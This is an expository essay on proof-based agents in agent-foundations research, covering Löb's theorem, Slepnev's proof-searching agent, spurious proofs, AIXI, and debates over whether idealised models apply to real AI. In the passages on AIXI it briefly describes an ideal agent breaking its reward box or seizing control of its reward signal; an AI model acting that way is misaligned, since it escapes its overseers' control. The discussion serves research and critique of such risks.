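# Proof-based agents as models of agency, and the objection that real agents are built differently

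## What a proof-based agent is, and what it leaves out

A proof-based agent is an idealised computer program that chooses what to do by searching for formal proofs about what would follow from each of its possible actions. The idea belongs to agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that uses mathematics to study what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and in an online community around it worked with such agents between about 2010 and 2016, largely because theorems about them are comparatively easy to prove. The best-known results concern programs that cooperate after reading one another's code, agents that cannot justify trusting the successors they build, and agents that make bad choices because of valid proofs.

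These researchers did not expect practical AI to work this way, and critics go further. They argue that people and trained AI systems act on learned judgement, run out of time, and are physical objects, so a theorem about a theorem prover that never runs out of time may not apply to any agent we will ever encounter. Assessing this objection requires some logic, because the results depend heavily on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 and on exactly how the agent uses proofs.

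### Formal systems and Peano Arithmetic

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference for deriving new sentences from old ones. The most familiar rule, modus ponens, derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A proof is a finite list of sentences in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, there must be a mechanical test for whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules, so a computer can check any supposed proof without understanding it. Writing proofs this way is tedious. Benjamin Church (2022), in *Provability Logic*, takes five lines to derive "if A then A" from a standard set of logical axioms.

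A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Consistency matters because every sentence in a system's language follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves them all.

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal system for the whole numbers. Its vocabulary has a symbol for zero, a symbol s for "the next number after" (so s(0) is 1 and s(s(0)) is 2), and signs for plus and times. Six axioms fix how these behave:

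1. Zero is not the next number after anything.
2. If s(x) = s(y), then x = y.
3. x + 0 = x.
4. x + s(y) = s(x + y).
5. x · 0 = 0.
6. x · s(y) = (x · y) + x.

PA adds induction to these axioms. For any property that a formula of arithmetic can express, if 0 has it, and if the successor of every number that has it also has it, then every number has it. A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 needs only two of the axioms. Axiom 4 turns s(0) + s(0) into s(s(0) + 0), and axiom 3 turns s(0) + 0 into s(0), which gives s(s(0)), or 2.

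Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength leaves some sentences about numbers neither provable nor refutable. Some of those sentences are true, so truth is different from provability in PA. Most of the trouble with proof-based agents comes from this difference.

### Programs and proofs as numbers

PA has no symbols for programs or proofs, so statements about them in PA use a code called Gödel numbering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* describes this as a purely mechanical routine that gives each symbol a number, then combines the numbers of a string of symbols into a single one. Church combines them by using them as exponents of successive primes. If the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the equals sign has the code 2, the formula "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it has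 a number too, and so does a program's source code.

Statements about what a program does can also be translated into arithmetic. As Church explains, every computable function has a formula that represents it in PA. If a program returns 7 on the input 3, for example, PA proves that the formula holds of 3 and 7, and that it doesn't hold of 3 and any other output. So "A() = left", which means that the program A returns "left", is shorthand for a very long sentence about whole numbers. If A does return "left", that sentence has a proof in PA that follows the computation step by step.

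Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the same translation works for provability. There is a formula Proof(p, x) that holds exactly when p is the number of a valid PA proof of the sentence numbered x. The sentence □P, read "box P", abbreviates "there is a number p such that Proof(p, x) holds, where x is the number of P". It is easy to confuse □P with the statement that PA proves P. The first is a sentence inside PA, a claim that a certain number exists. The second is a remark about PA from outside. Löb isolated three facts that connect them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists:

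1. If PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
2. PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
3. PA proves □P → □□P.

The first holds because a proof of P is a finite object that PA can check by calculation. The second holds because a proof of "if P then Q" and a proof of P can be combined into a proof of Q by adding one line, which applies modus ponens. The third holds because PA can itself carry out the argument for the first.

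The last tool is self-reference. Gödel's diagonal lemma guarantees that for any property F that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence ψ for which PA proves "ψ if and only if the number of ψ has property F". Because no finite string can literally contain itself, ψ contains instructions for building a string, and that string is ψ. Church compares this to an English sentence in the style of the philosopher W. V. Quine: "when preceded by its quotation is unprovable" when preceded by its quotation is unprovable. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own source code, and it lets a program reason about its own text.

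### Löb's theorem

Anyone who relies on PA believes that whatever it proves is true. In symbols, that belief is □P → P, for every sentence P. It would be convenient if PA proved all these implications. Löb showed that it proves them only where they add nothing:

> If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The theorem settled a question that the logician Leon Henkin had posed in 1952. Gödel had worked with a sentence equivalent to the statement that PA does not prove it, which is unprovable and therefore true. Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H that is equivalent to the statement that PA does prove it. PA proves □H → H because H is constructed to be equivalent to □H, so by Löb's theorem PA proves H. Without the theorem, either answer looks consistent, since H is true if PA proves it and false if PA does not.

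The proof assumes that PA proves □P → P. It uses a sentence ψ, obtained from the diagonal lemma, that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". Every line below is a theorem of PA.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → P). This is the self-referring sentence.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → P)). Take the left-to-right half of line 1 and apply fact 1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → P). Apply fact 2 to line 2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □P). Apply fact 2 again, to the box on the right of line 3.
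5. □ψ → □□ψ. This is fact 3.
6. □ψ → □P. Combine lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → P. Combine line 6 with the assumption □P → P.
8. ψ. Line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1, so ψ follows.
9. □ψ. Apply fact 1 to line 8.
10. P. Apply modus ponens to lines 7 and 9.

Only line 7 uses the assumption; the first six lines hold for any P. The argument closely resembles a known paradox. If we replace "provable" with "true", ψ becomes "if this sentence is true, then P", and similar steps appear to establish any P. PA avoids the paradox because the step from □P to P requires the assumption.

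Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. An implication with a false conclusion is equivalent to the denial of its premise, so □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA does not prove a contradiction, that is, that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that it is.

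The limit applies only to what PA proves about itself; a stronger system can prove PA consistent. Still, an agent that draws every conclusion from PA cannot establish in general that PA's theorems are true. Church calls such systems "maximally modest" because they prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true" only for sentences they prove anyway.

Patrick LaVictoire, who wrote an introduction to the theorem for MIRI, explained why an AI safety institute cared about it. In a passage that MIRI's *New report* reproduces, he wrote that the theorem illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

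### The agent

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev published such an algorithm in 2010, in a post titled *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. He was addressing a small version of an old puzzle about free will. A deterministic program can return only one answer, so in what sense could it have returned another, and how can it compare its options if all but one are impossible?

Slepnev's setting has two programs. The world, U(), runs and returns a number that measures how well things went. Somewhere inside, it calls the agent, A(), which returns an action. The agent has the source code of both. Neither program takes any input, a feature that *Controlling Constant Programs*, a companion post, singles out as the strange part. In an ordinary control problem the outcome depends on some variable, and the controller sets the variable. Here there is no variable to set. U() has one fixed value,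 and the agent must work out for itself how that value hangs on its own answer. It does so by looking for proofs:

```
def A():
    result = {}        # the proved result for each action
    for proof in (all PA proofs up to length N, in a fixed order):
        if proof ends in "if A() = a then U() = u" and a not in result:
            result[a] = u
        if every action has a result:
            stop searching
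    return the action a with the largest result[a]
```

This program keeps the first result it finds for each action and stops once it has one for every action. Slepnev's original keeps searching up to the length limit and takes the largest value it has found. Both need a default answer in case the search finds nothing.

A world with two actions is enough to see the program at work. *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a later tutorial, uses one that pays 10 or 5. Here the payments are 100 and 0:

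```
def U():
    if A() == "left":
        return 100
    else:
        return 0
```

One natural proof starts by assuming that A() = left. The test in the first line of U then succeeds and U returns 100, so if A() = left then U() = 100. The other natural proof starts by assuming that A() = right. The test then fails and U returns 0, so if A() = right then U() = 0. Neither proof depends on how A is defined, because the definition of U is enough. If the search finds these two proofs before any others about the two actions, A records 100 for left and 0 for right, stops, and returns "left". U receives that answer and returns 100.

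The second of those theorems has a false premise, because A does not go right. In logic, an implication with a false premise is true no matter what it concludes, so "if A() = right then U() = 1,000" is also true. Slepnev explains why the agent nevertheless doesn't find a proof of that sentence and act on it. If A recorded 1,000 for right, it would go right, and the premise would be true. U() would then have to equal 1,000, but the code of U would return 0, so PA would have proved something false. As long as PA proves only truths, then, the recorded result for the action that the agent *takes* is correct.

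The argument gives no such guarantee about the action the agent does not take. A spurious proof is therefore possible. This is a valid proof that an action has a bad result, but it is valid only because the agent does not take that action. The example had to assume which proofs come first for this reason.

Slepnev's own example was Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A player can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box that always holds $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects the player to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. In code, the world calls A() twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. Short proofs show that taking only the closed box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, so the agent takes only the closed box.

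A commenter asked what the theorem proving added, since one could replace each call to A() with a fixed answer and see which answer gave the best outcome. Slepnev conceded that it added little in a world this simple. It helps when the world contains a second program, written differently, that provably returns the same answer as A, because the proof search can find this copy and simple substitution would miss it.

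### Three meanings of "substrate"

Much of the criticism amounts to the claim that real agents have a different substrate, meaning that they are made of something else. But "substrate" can mean at least three things, and people often mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

The objection that real agents are built differently can be about how they reason. The model assumes an agent that acts only on what a fixed formal system proves, whereas a person or a trained neural network reasons heuristically, acting on learned or approximate judgements and using proof, if at all, as one tool among others. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that formal logic alone, the bare manipulation of symbols, is a poor model of how agents inside a world reason, and that repairing the model removes the basis for the difficulties that Löb's theorem creates. If that is right, some of the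 famous results are products of the modelling choice.

The second meaning is the computing budget. The model assumes that the agent can finish its search however large N is, whereas a real agent has limited memory and must often answer soon. An alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10¹³⁰ strings of 100 symbols, and a PA proof about even a small program is far longer than 100 symbols. In the discussion under his post, Slepnev called the scheme "completely impractical" and suggested that an agent that accepts proofs from others, for instance by reading books on game theory, might be more realistic.

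The length limit bothered him because it was an arbitrary constant that nothing in the world program determines. In his next version, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), he gave the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that immediately settles whether a sentence has a proof and that no computer can contain. Critch (2016) tried to close this gap between the model and real computers in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. He observed that the theorems of Löb and Gödel describe systems with unbounded resources for writing and evaluating proofs, and he set out to prove a version of Löb's theorem for systems with bounded resources.

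The last sense in which real agents are built differently is their hardware. The model assumes that the agent is a piece of program text which the world calls by name, whereas a real agent is a physical machine with no labelled boundary between it and the rest of the world. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* raises this point against a rival approach, which represents the agent's action as a single node in a causal diagram. An accurate enough description of the situation would show the agent arising from transistors, neurons or subatomic particles, and it is not obvious which of these the node should include.

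On this third count the model is less unrealistic than it first looks. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of AI alignment, described embedded agency on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the study of agents that are part of the physical world. She contrasted it with the classical picture in reinforcement learning, where an agent is an input channel and an output channel, with no physical world. Slepnev's agent falls between the two. It is part of the world program, may have copies there that it hasn't been told about, and has to discover how the world depends on it. But the world program U can only call the agent A, and cannot overheat A, cut its power or overwrite part of its memory while A is still searching.

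A system can differ from the proof-based agent in some of these three senses but not others. A theorem prover on a laptop reasons as the proof-based agent does, but with little computing power and on hardware that can fail. A mathematical model of a learner with unlimited time differs only in how it reasons. So an objection to one assumption may not affect a result that depends on another.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses only three facts about □ and one self-referring sentence. Whether the theorem applies to a trained network depends on whether anything in the network's reasoning behaves enough like □, and that has to be argued case by case. Researchers' results about A() also need to be argued case by case before they can be applied to an agent that judges by heuristics, runs short of time and has a body that can break.

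## The case for studying agents that act on proofs

Researchers chose to study proof-based agents although they knew how much real agents differ from them. They chose them because the main alternative around 2010 could not express the questions they were asking, and because they believed people should learn to solve a problem in an idealised setting before attempting it in a realistic one.

### AIXI, an ideal agent outside its world

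AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, was the best-known mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. It sends actions to an environment and receives observations and a numerical reward in return. It doesn't know what the environment is, so it treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing its observations. It discards the programs that conflict with what it has observed and weights the rest by simplicity. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program 10 bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. Roughly, AIXI then works out the reward that each remaining program predicts for each plan, takes the weighted average for each plan, and follows the plan with the highest average.

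No computer can run AIXI, but it is a precise account of how to learn about an unknown world and act well in it. Nate Soares (2015), in *MIRI’s Approach*, credited Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg with showing how to use brute force to solve essentially any reinforcement learning problem, in which an agent learns from rewards.

Soares also explained where this solution stops working. Suppose the environment is a box that asks questions and scores the answers. AIXI's method is safe only if the box is indestructible. Otherwise, the plan with the highest score is probably to break the box open and make it give the highest score forever. Or suppose we have a computer the size of Jupiter and want it to make as much diamond as possible. AIXI's hypotheses don't help, because each is a program that predicts signals, and AIXI never looks inside the program to count carbon atoms. Soares wrote that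 nobody knew how to program a diamond-maker, even with a computer that large.

The limitation of AIXI that matters most for proof-based agents is that its models of the world don't include AIXI itself. Each of its hypotheses is a program that a computer could run, and AIXI is not, so no hypothesis can contain it. AIXI therefore cannot represent the problem Slepnev set his agent, which is to discover how the world depends on the agent's own answer, or the problem of dealing with a program that has read its code. In a reply to a commenter, Soares contrasted AIXI, which is large enough to contain every environment it considers, with the algorithms he was looking for, which would have to model a world from inside that world.

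### Why the work used logic

An agent inside its world has to reason about programs, including its own, without running them. If it ran its own program to find out what that program returns, that run would start another, and so on without end.

Standard probability theory doesn't solve this. Its axioms assign probability 1 to anything that follows from what the reasoner knows and probability 0 to anything that contradicts it. A's source code determines what A returns, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner that knows the code assigns probability 1 to the action it will take and 0 to every other action before comparing them. In logic, by contrast, we can write down "A() = right" and derive consequences from it without knowing whether it is true.

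Soares (2016) made this case to sceptics in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, had asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess recent MIRI papers while it decided whether to fund the institute. One paper concerned a theorem prover that reasons about proofs in its own formal system. A reviewer took the underlying worry to be about a powerful agent that proves theorems about the world, and so must prove theorems about other systems that prove theorems. Soares called this more or less right, but emphasised "basic gaps in our models of what it means to do good reasoning". He thought these gaps were especially bad for reasoning about long computations, and worse still when the computation is the reasoner's own source code. Logic was mathematics' main tool for handling claims like "this program outputs 7",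 and he said MIRI would happily use better tools as they became available.

Another reviewer thought MIRI expected robust reasoning to be so similar to logical reasoning that obstacles to proofs would also be obstacles for practical reasoners. Soares disagreed, writing that practical advanced AI "will almost certainly not be logic-based" and that the systems he had in mind needed to resemble theorem provers no more than humans do. He did expect any general AI to face logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had time to work out. He also said that building real AI systems out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal". MIRI hoped the theorem-proving paper would encourage researchers who verify software to develop tools for programs that adapt and change.

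LaVictoire gave a more modest reason. He and his colleagues studied deterministic objects in formal systems because such objects are easier to analyse and prove theorems about. He was replying to a reader of his introduction to Löb's theorem, who had asked why the problem had to be solvable in pure logic when numerical methods handle particular cases of many problems that pure mathematics cannot solve in general. LaVictoire compared the approach to looking under the streetlight before going further into the dark.

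The comparison concedes a lot, because the man in the old joke searches for his keys under a streetlight, where he can see better, although he dropped them somewhere else. LaVictoire's defence was that researchers would go on to add randomness, limited computation and other realistic complications. He hoped that many of the phenomena would still hold, and he said that plenty already had. One of his examples was a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, under which programs cooperate as before if the limits are large enough. This is a mathematical claim that anyone can check. If logic is only the convenient place to start, the results need this kind of checking before anyone relies on them elsewhere.

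### Unbounded analysis and the example of chess

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, called the general method unbounded analysis. It means studying how a program would solve a problem if it had more computing power than any physical machine could have, before looking for a practical solution. He and Soares illustrated it with the history of chess.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that appeared to play chess. He argued, correctly, that someone was hiding inside it. *MIRI's Approach* recounts that he also argued that no machine could play chess. Each step in a calculating machine like Charles Babbage's follows necessarily from the one before, but chess players choose their moves, and Poe could not see how gears might choose a move.

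In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a program could play perfect chess. It would list every legal move, every reply, and so on until every line of play had ended. The list is finite because a game ends in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program would label each final position as a win, draw or loss, then work backwards, assuming that each player picks their best move. When it got back to the current position, it would have found a perfect move by purely mechanical steps.

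No computer could finish this search, so Shannon also described imperfect programs that look only some moves ahead and then judge the position, for instance by counting the pieces. Beating the world champion took another 47 years and several new ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, still searched a tree of moves, as Shannon's ideal program did.

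Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who cannot say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power is confused about what the problem involves. A practical program would also run on an unlimited computer, so if we cannot write a program that solves the problem there, we cannot write a practical one either.

He gave four reasons for working in unrealistic settings:

- It is easier to clear up a confusion in the simplest setting that contains it. Poe would have learned more from Shannon's outline than from the code of Deep Blue.
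- People can agree on what follows from a precise model. Hutter had specified AIXI completely, so when critics pointed out that it would try to seize control of its own reward signal, nobody could reply that they had meant something else.
- More capable systems may be less idiosyncratic. Early chess programs had odd habits that came from their particular algorithms, whereas modern ones look to a human as if they are just making good moves.
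- Existing AI programs often cannot display the problem. None could reason freely about rewriting itself, so a working demonstration would have had to fake that part.

The claim about capable systems is the weakest of these when applied to agency. Every chess position has a correct value, and better programs estimate it more closely. Nobody has shown that there is a comparable standard for how an agent should reason about itself, or that proving theorems about its own code comes close to that standard.

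Yudkowsky also conceded that the method has pitfalls. A researcher can simplify away the confusing part. For example, a model meant to show how an agent could trust a successor it builds might let the agent simulate the successor exactly. This removes the difficulty, but only by requiring the agent to be larger than anything it builds. A researcher can also hide the confusing part in an undefined term, for instance by saying that an agent adds up the effects of its actions "plus a term for any damage to its own hardware" without saying how to calculate that term. Yudkowsky thought it was a warning sign of both mistakes if a paper was very easy to write. His remedy was to state exactly what the model leaves out and to require the next model to include it.

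The remaining pitfall is that nobody can run the code, so mistakes that a test would catch can go unnoticed. Proof is the main substitute for testing, which is a good reason to prefer agents that are easy to prove things about. Slepnev's agent is easy to prove things about because its program has no undefined terms, and anyone can derive by hand what it does in a small world. It also keeps the self-reference that AIXI lacks, though it simplifies by leaving out the agent's body.

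### The argument and its weak premise

Put together, the defenders' argument goes roughly like this:

1. A general AI will have to reason about programs, including its own code and other agents like it, without time to work out everything that follows from what it knows.
2. Nobody knows how to write a program that does this well, even with unlimited computing power. AIXI doesn't do it, because it stands outside its world.
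3. If we cannot solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, we are confused about what the problem involves.
4. Proof-based agents are among the simplest agents that have to reason about themselves, and logic is the best-developed language for describing them, so they are a good place to find out what confuses us.
5. What confuses us in the ideal case also matters in the real one. **This is the weak premise.**
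6. Therefore, studying proof-based agents should help us to understand and design real ones, even if no real agent is proof-based.

The defenders knew they were relying on the fifth premise. *MIRI's Approach* proposes to find research problems by asking what we would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. In it, Soares says the controversial claim is that solving such problems will help make AI safer whatever its architecture. Yudkowsky granted that the logical setting might introduce difficulties that an agent reasoning with probabilities would not face. If so, he thought, the sceptic has the clear task of showing how probabilistic reasoning avoids them.

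Soares supported the premise with historical examples. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out a theory of computation before there were computers to use it on. Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability a rigorous foundation after centuries of attempts to formalise uncertainty had led to paradoxes. AI researchers now use probability theory constantly, though none of them builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner. These examples show that work on an ideal case can prove useful decades later, but they are all successes, and some idealisations in physics have failed. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, mention Einstein's model of a static universe and the mechanical models of the ether that was supposed to carry light.

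Even the chess example supports the premise less than it seems to. Shannon's ideal program helped because practical programs turned out to be cut-down versions of it, searching the same tree less deeply. Critics dispute that practical agents will be cut-down versions of a proof-based agent.

A commenter on *MIRI's Approach* argued that assuming unlimited computing power can draw attention to the wrong part of a problem. Soares had asked how an agent could keep the goal of making diamond when it discovers that atoms are made of smaller particles. The commenter replied that this question arises only if the agent has one true model of the world, as AIXI's framework assumes. An agent with limited resources would keep several models at different levels of detail and switch between them, so its problem would be to keep those models connected. The underlying difficulty remains, but it has changed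 enough that a solution to the original problem might not help.

Another exchange concerned the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from hand-written rules. Soares said their builders could have claimed that only messy, special-purpose rules would ever work. They would have been wrong, he said, because Judea Pearl and others later developed a general theory of probabilistic reasoning that replaced a whole class of such rules. A commenter answered that Pearl's methods displaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. The commenter said that in most other areas, including vision and speech recognition, the rules survived until neural networks replaced them, and that those networks came more from experiment than from theory.

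Soares's reply to the reviewers suggests why he still thought the bet worthwhile. He agreed that people would probably not have a principled understanding of how early smarter-than-human AI systems reason, but he guessed that he and the reviewers disagreed mainly about how hard it is to make such a system safe without that understanding. The argument is therefore more persuasive to someone who thinks trial and error will be too dangerous.

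*Why Agent Foundations?*, a later essay, defends the search for exact concepts on similar grounds, without any theorem provers. Its example is a secure device that leaks a radio signal. If engineers ensure only that the signal has zero correlation with the data inside, a clever adversary can still extract the data from subtler statistical patterns. The adversary gets nothing if the engineers instead ensure that the signal and the data have zero mutual information, which means that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. The essay grants that people sometimes find a secure method before they can prove it secure, as they did with one type of cipher, but argues that without the right concept they can't tell whether they have succeeded. This argument makes exact theory look valuable for real systems, but it doesn't favour proof-based agents over any other exact model.

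### When a false model can teach something true

Scientists in every field use models they know to be false, so the falsity of this one is only a weak objection to it. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the philosopher Michael Weisberg defined idealisation as intentionally introducing distortion into scientific theories. In *Idealization* (2014), Elliott-Graves and Weisberg distinguished three types and argued that each has its own justification. In Galilean idealisation, scientists simplify a problem to make it solvable and expect to put the complications back later. In minimalist idealisation, they keep only the factors that produce the phenomenon and permanently leave out everything else. In the third type, they build multiple models of the same thing, each with different distortions.

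LaVictoire's streetlight reply is a Galilean defence, so someone eventually has to put the complications back. Yudkowsky's claim that a simple setting exposes the confusing part is closer to a minimalist defence, and it is true only if the omitted features have no bearing on the confusion. Both acknowledge that real agents don't search for proofs, so a critic who only points this out has not answered either of them. The critic has to show that a particular result depends on the proof search.

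In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the biologist Richard Levins (1966) proposed a way to investigate this kind of dependence. He estimated that a faithful model of interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Since biologists have to simplify, he suggested treating the same problem with several models that simplify it differently. If the models agree, the result, which he called a robust theorem, probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them.

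One of his robust theorems was that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two distinct habitats, another with a continuous range of environments, and a third that tracked genes.

His example of a fragile theorem is even more useful here. A standard equation for the growth of a population is

> dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population, r is its rate of increase and K is the number that the environment can support. From this equation one can derive that species with a high r have smaller populations on average. When K varies, a high r makes the population climb faster towards K from below, but it also makes the population crash faster when it is above K. Another biologist had derived the same result from a different model, of predators and prey, which had no K in it. But Levins did not count this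 as real support. In both models a high r speeds up the crash, which nobody had intended r to mean and which may not be true of actual species.

He then noted that the result can reverse if something outside the model also kills a fixed fraction p of the population, which adds −px to the right-hand side. If K is constant, the population settles where r(K − x)/K = p, which gives x = K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.25, a species with r = 0.5 settles at 500 and one with r = 1 settles at 750, so the species that grows faster now has the larger population.

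Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence if they share the assumption we are worried about. If researchers found the same difficulty in ten different agents that all search for proofs in PA, we would learn almost nothing about whether a trained neural network has it.

### The robustness test

The robustness test applies this idea to one model at a time. We replace an unrealistic assumption in the model with a more realistic one and check whether the result still holds. Luo and Chua give an example from physics. In 1913 Niels Bohr modelled the hydrogen atom with an electron that obeys Newton's mechanics, although electrons in low orbits move fast enough for relativity to matter. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity. His version gave more accurate energy levels and reduced to Bohr's at low speeds, so Bohr's main results had not depended on leaving relativity out.

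Some philosophers object that scientists can almost never remove all of a model's idealisations, because nobody has a complete description of the real thing to compare it with. Luo and Chua agree, but they think scientists can still check a model against a less idealised one, such as Sommerfeld's atom, which still had a proton with no internal structure. This weaker standard suits agency, since nobody has a complete theory of a real agent either.

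To test a result about proof-based agents, we first state it without mentioning proofs. "PA proves that both programs cooperate" becomes "two programs that read each other's code can cooperate without either being exploited". We then make the agent's reasoning, computing power or hardware more realistic, one at a time. If the result still holds, it did not depend on the assumption we removed, at least over the range we tried. If it holds only under some new condition, such as a large enough computing budget, we have to ask whether real agents meet that condition. If it disappears, we should not attribute it to real agents. Luo and Chua trace this last rule to the philosopher John Earman, who held that an effect is not genuine if it vanishes when the idealisations are removed.

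Earman's rule requires care when the result is a problem for the agents being modeled. If a different kind of reasoner escapes a problem that troubles proof-based agents, a critic will say the problem was never real, while a defender can say the model exposed a requirement that the new reasoner happens to meet. Both can be right. But the defender should not be able to claim success whatever happens, so it matters whether people found the new reasoner by studying the problem or would have built it anyway.

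A model's assumptions also may not be cleanly separable. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice (2019) criticises the common view that a model divides into accurate parts, which make it work, and inaccurate parts, which distort only what is irrelevant. His criticism applies to the proof search in A(), which is how the agent reasons, how it recognises copies of itself, and what uses up its time. If we limit the length of the proofs, we change both what the agent can know about itself and how long it takes to decide. If a result then disappears, we still have to find out which of the two effects was responsible.

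## The case that the model misrepresents real agents

Critics who say that real agents are built differently tend to make one of four complaints: that real agents reason by heuristics, that there may be no ideal agent for them to approximate, that nobody can test the work on existing systems, or that researchers chose the problem because it was easy to state. An answer to one often doesn't answer the others.

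### Real agents reason by heuristics

A technical adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project reviewed MIRI's paper on a theorem prover that reasons about its own formal system, and concluded that the paper's problem probably isn't an issue in our world. In the review, which Soares quotes, the adviser expected real agents to rely on heuristics and use logic only where it helps, rather than base all their reasoning on proofs. The adviser doubted that a problem in the foundations of logic was relevant to such agents.

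The difference could matter because the proof of Löb's theorem repeatedly uses the fact that if P and "if P then Q" are both provable, Q is provable too. This fails if we replace "provable" with "at least 90% likely". An agent can be 90% sure of both P and "if P then Q" but only 80% sure of Q, because the two 10% chances of error can add up. After nine such steps in a row, the agent's confidence in the first sentence no longer guarantees any confidence in the last. The proof of Löb's theorem doesn't work for this agent, so any result that depends on the theorem needs a new proof and may turn out to be false.

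Soares accepted that real agents will rely on heuristics. He replied that if a heuristic approximates something that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either. He also pointed out that diagonalisation isn't specific to logic. Diagonalisation is the trick of building an object that consults a rule about itself and then does the opposite, and it works on predictors of every kind:

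```
def D():
    if predict(D) == "left":
        return "right"
    else:
        return "left"
```

Here `predict` can be a theorem prover, a table of answers or a neural network trained on millions of programs. If it predicts that D will return "left", D returns "right", and if it predicts "right", D returns "left". The prediction is therefore wrong whether it comes from a proof or a heuristic. Soares concluded that people designing heuristics that reason sensibly about themselves need to know which kinds of self-reference are reliable and which fail.

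But a heuristic reasoner can be unsure, which the example rules out. Suppose `predict` gives a probability that D will return "left", and D goes left when that probability is below one half. If D reads the probability exactly, every prediction is still off by at least one half. If D can read it only with a small random error, a prediction of one half makes D go left about half the time, so the prediction is correct. In 2013 Yudkowsky mentioned a similar idea from Paul Christiano, a researcher then working with MIRI. Christiano interprets a related limit, that a formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences, as an artefact of demanding infinite precision.

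Diagonalisation therefore shows that heuristic reasoners can have problems with self-reference, but not that they have the same problems as A(). The other half of Soares's reply, about approximations, works only if the heuristics approximate a proof search. A critic has no reason to grant this for a neural network, because training adjusts the network to do well on its tasks and never compares it with a theorem prover.

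Soares conceded much of this. Another adviser, who shared Christiano's doubts about whether the obstacle was real, predicted that principled probabilistic reasoning wouldn't meet analogous problems with "reflection", a system's reasoning about itself. The adviser thought the problems probably don't arise for probabilistic reasoners who judge their own reliability on the same kinds of evidence that people use. Soares agreed with most of the adviser's comments, including the prediction, and remarked that "humans manage to more-or-less trust themselves most of the time". He said one of MIRI's aims was to turn such intuitions into mathematics. By 2016 the two sides largely agreed that the specific difficulty would probably not carry over to real systems, but they still disagreed about whether anyone needed to know exactly why.

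### There may be no clean theory of agency

The defenders' analogy with chess assumed that practical agents approximate some ideal, as chess programs approximate Shannon's perfect player. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether agency has such an ideal. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness.

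Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like fitness in evolutionary biology than like momentum in physics. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is at least as important a concept, but nobody can write down a simple formula for a beetle's fitness, because it would have to include the beetle's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo suspected intelligence is like this too because human reasoning is messy, and so are neural networks, the closest copies of it that anyone has built. If he was right, theorems about an ideal reasoner might have little to do with real ones.

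Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, agreed that rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but said this was no reason to stop looking for a theory. Biologists can't write down a fitness function, but the theory of evolution still explains a great deal about why animals resemble one another. Demski thought researchers who study minds should want something similar.

Ngo then narrowed his objection. He agreed that a theory of intelligence would be worth having, but doubted that anyone would find it by studying the limit of perfect rationality. He argued that biologists would probably not have discovered natural selection by doing mathematics about organisms that live forever or have infinitely many children, and that "perfect fitness" is meaningless even now that they have the theory. Demski partly agreed about the limit, but said that MIRI had inherited the idea of perfect rationality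 from older decision theory and was trying to make it more realistic. A proof-based agent is only partly realistic. Its code is part of its world, unlike AIXI's, but it can finish any search, however long.

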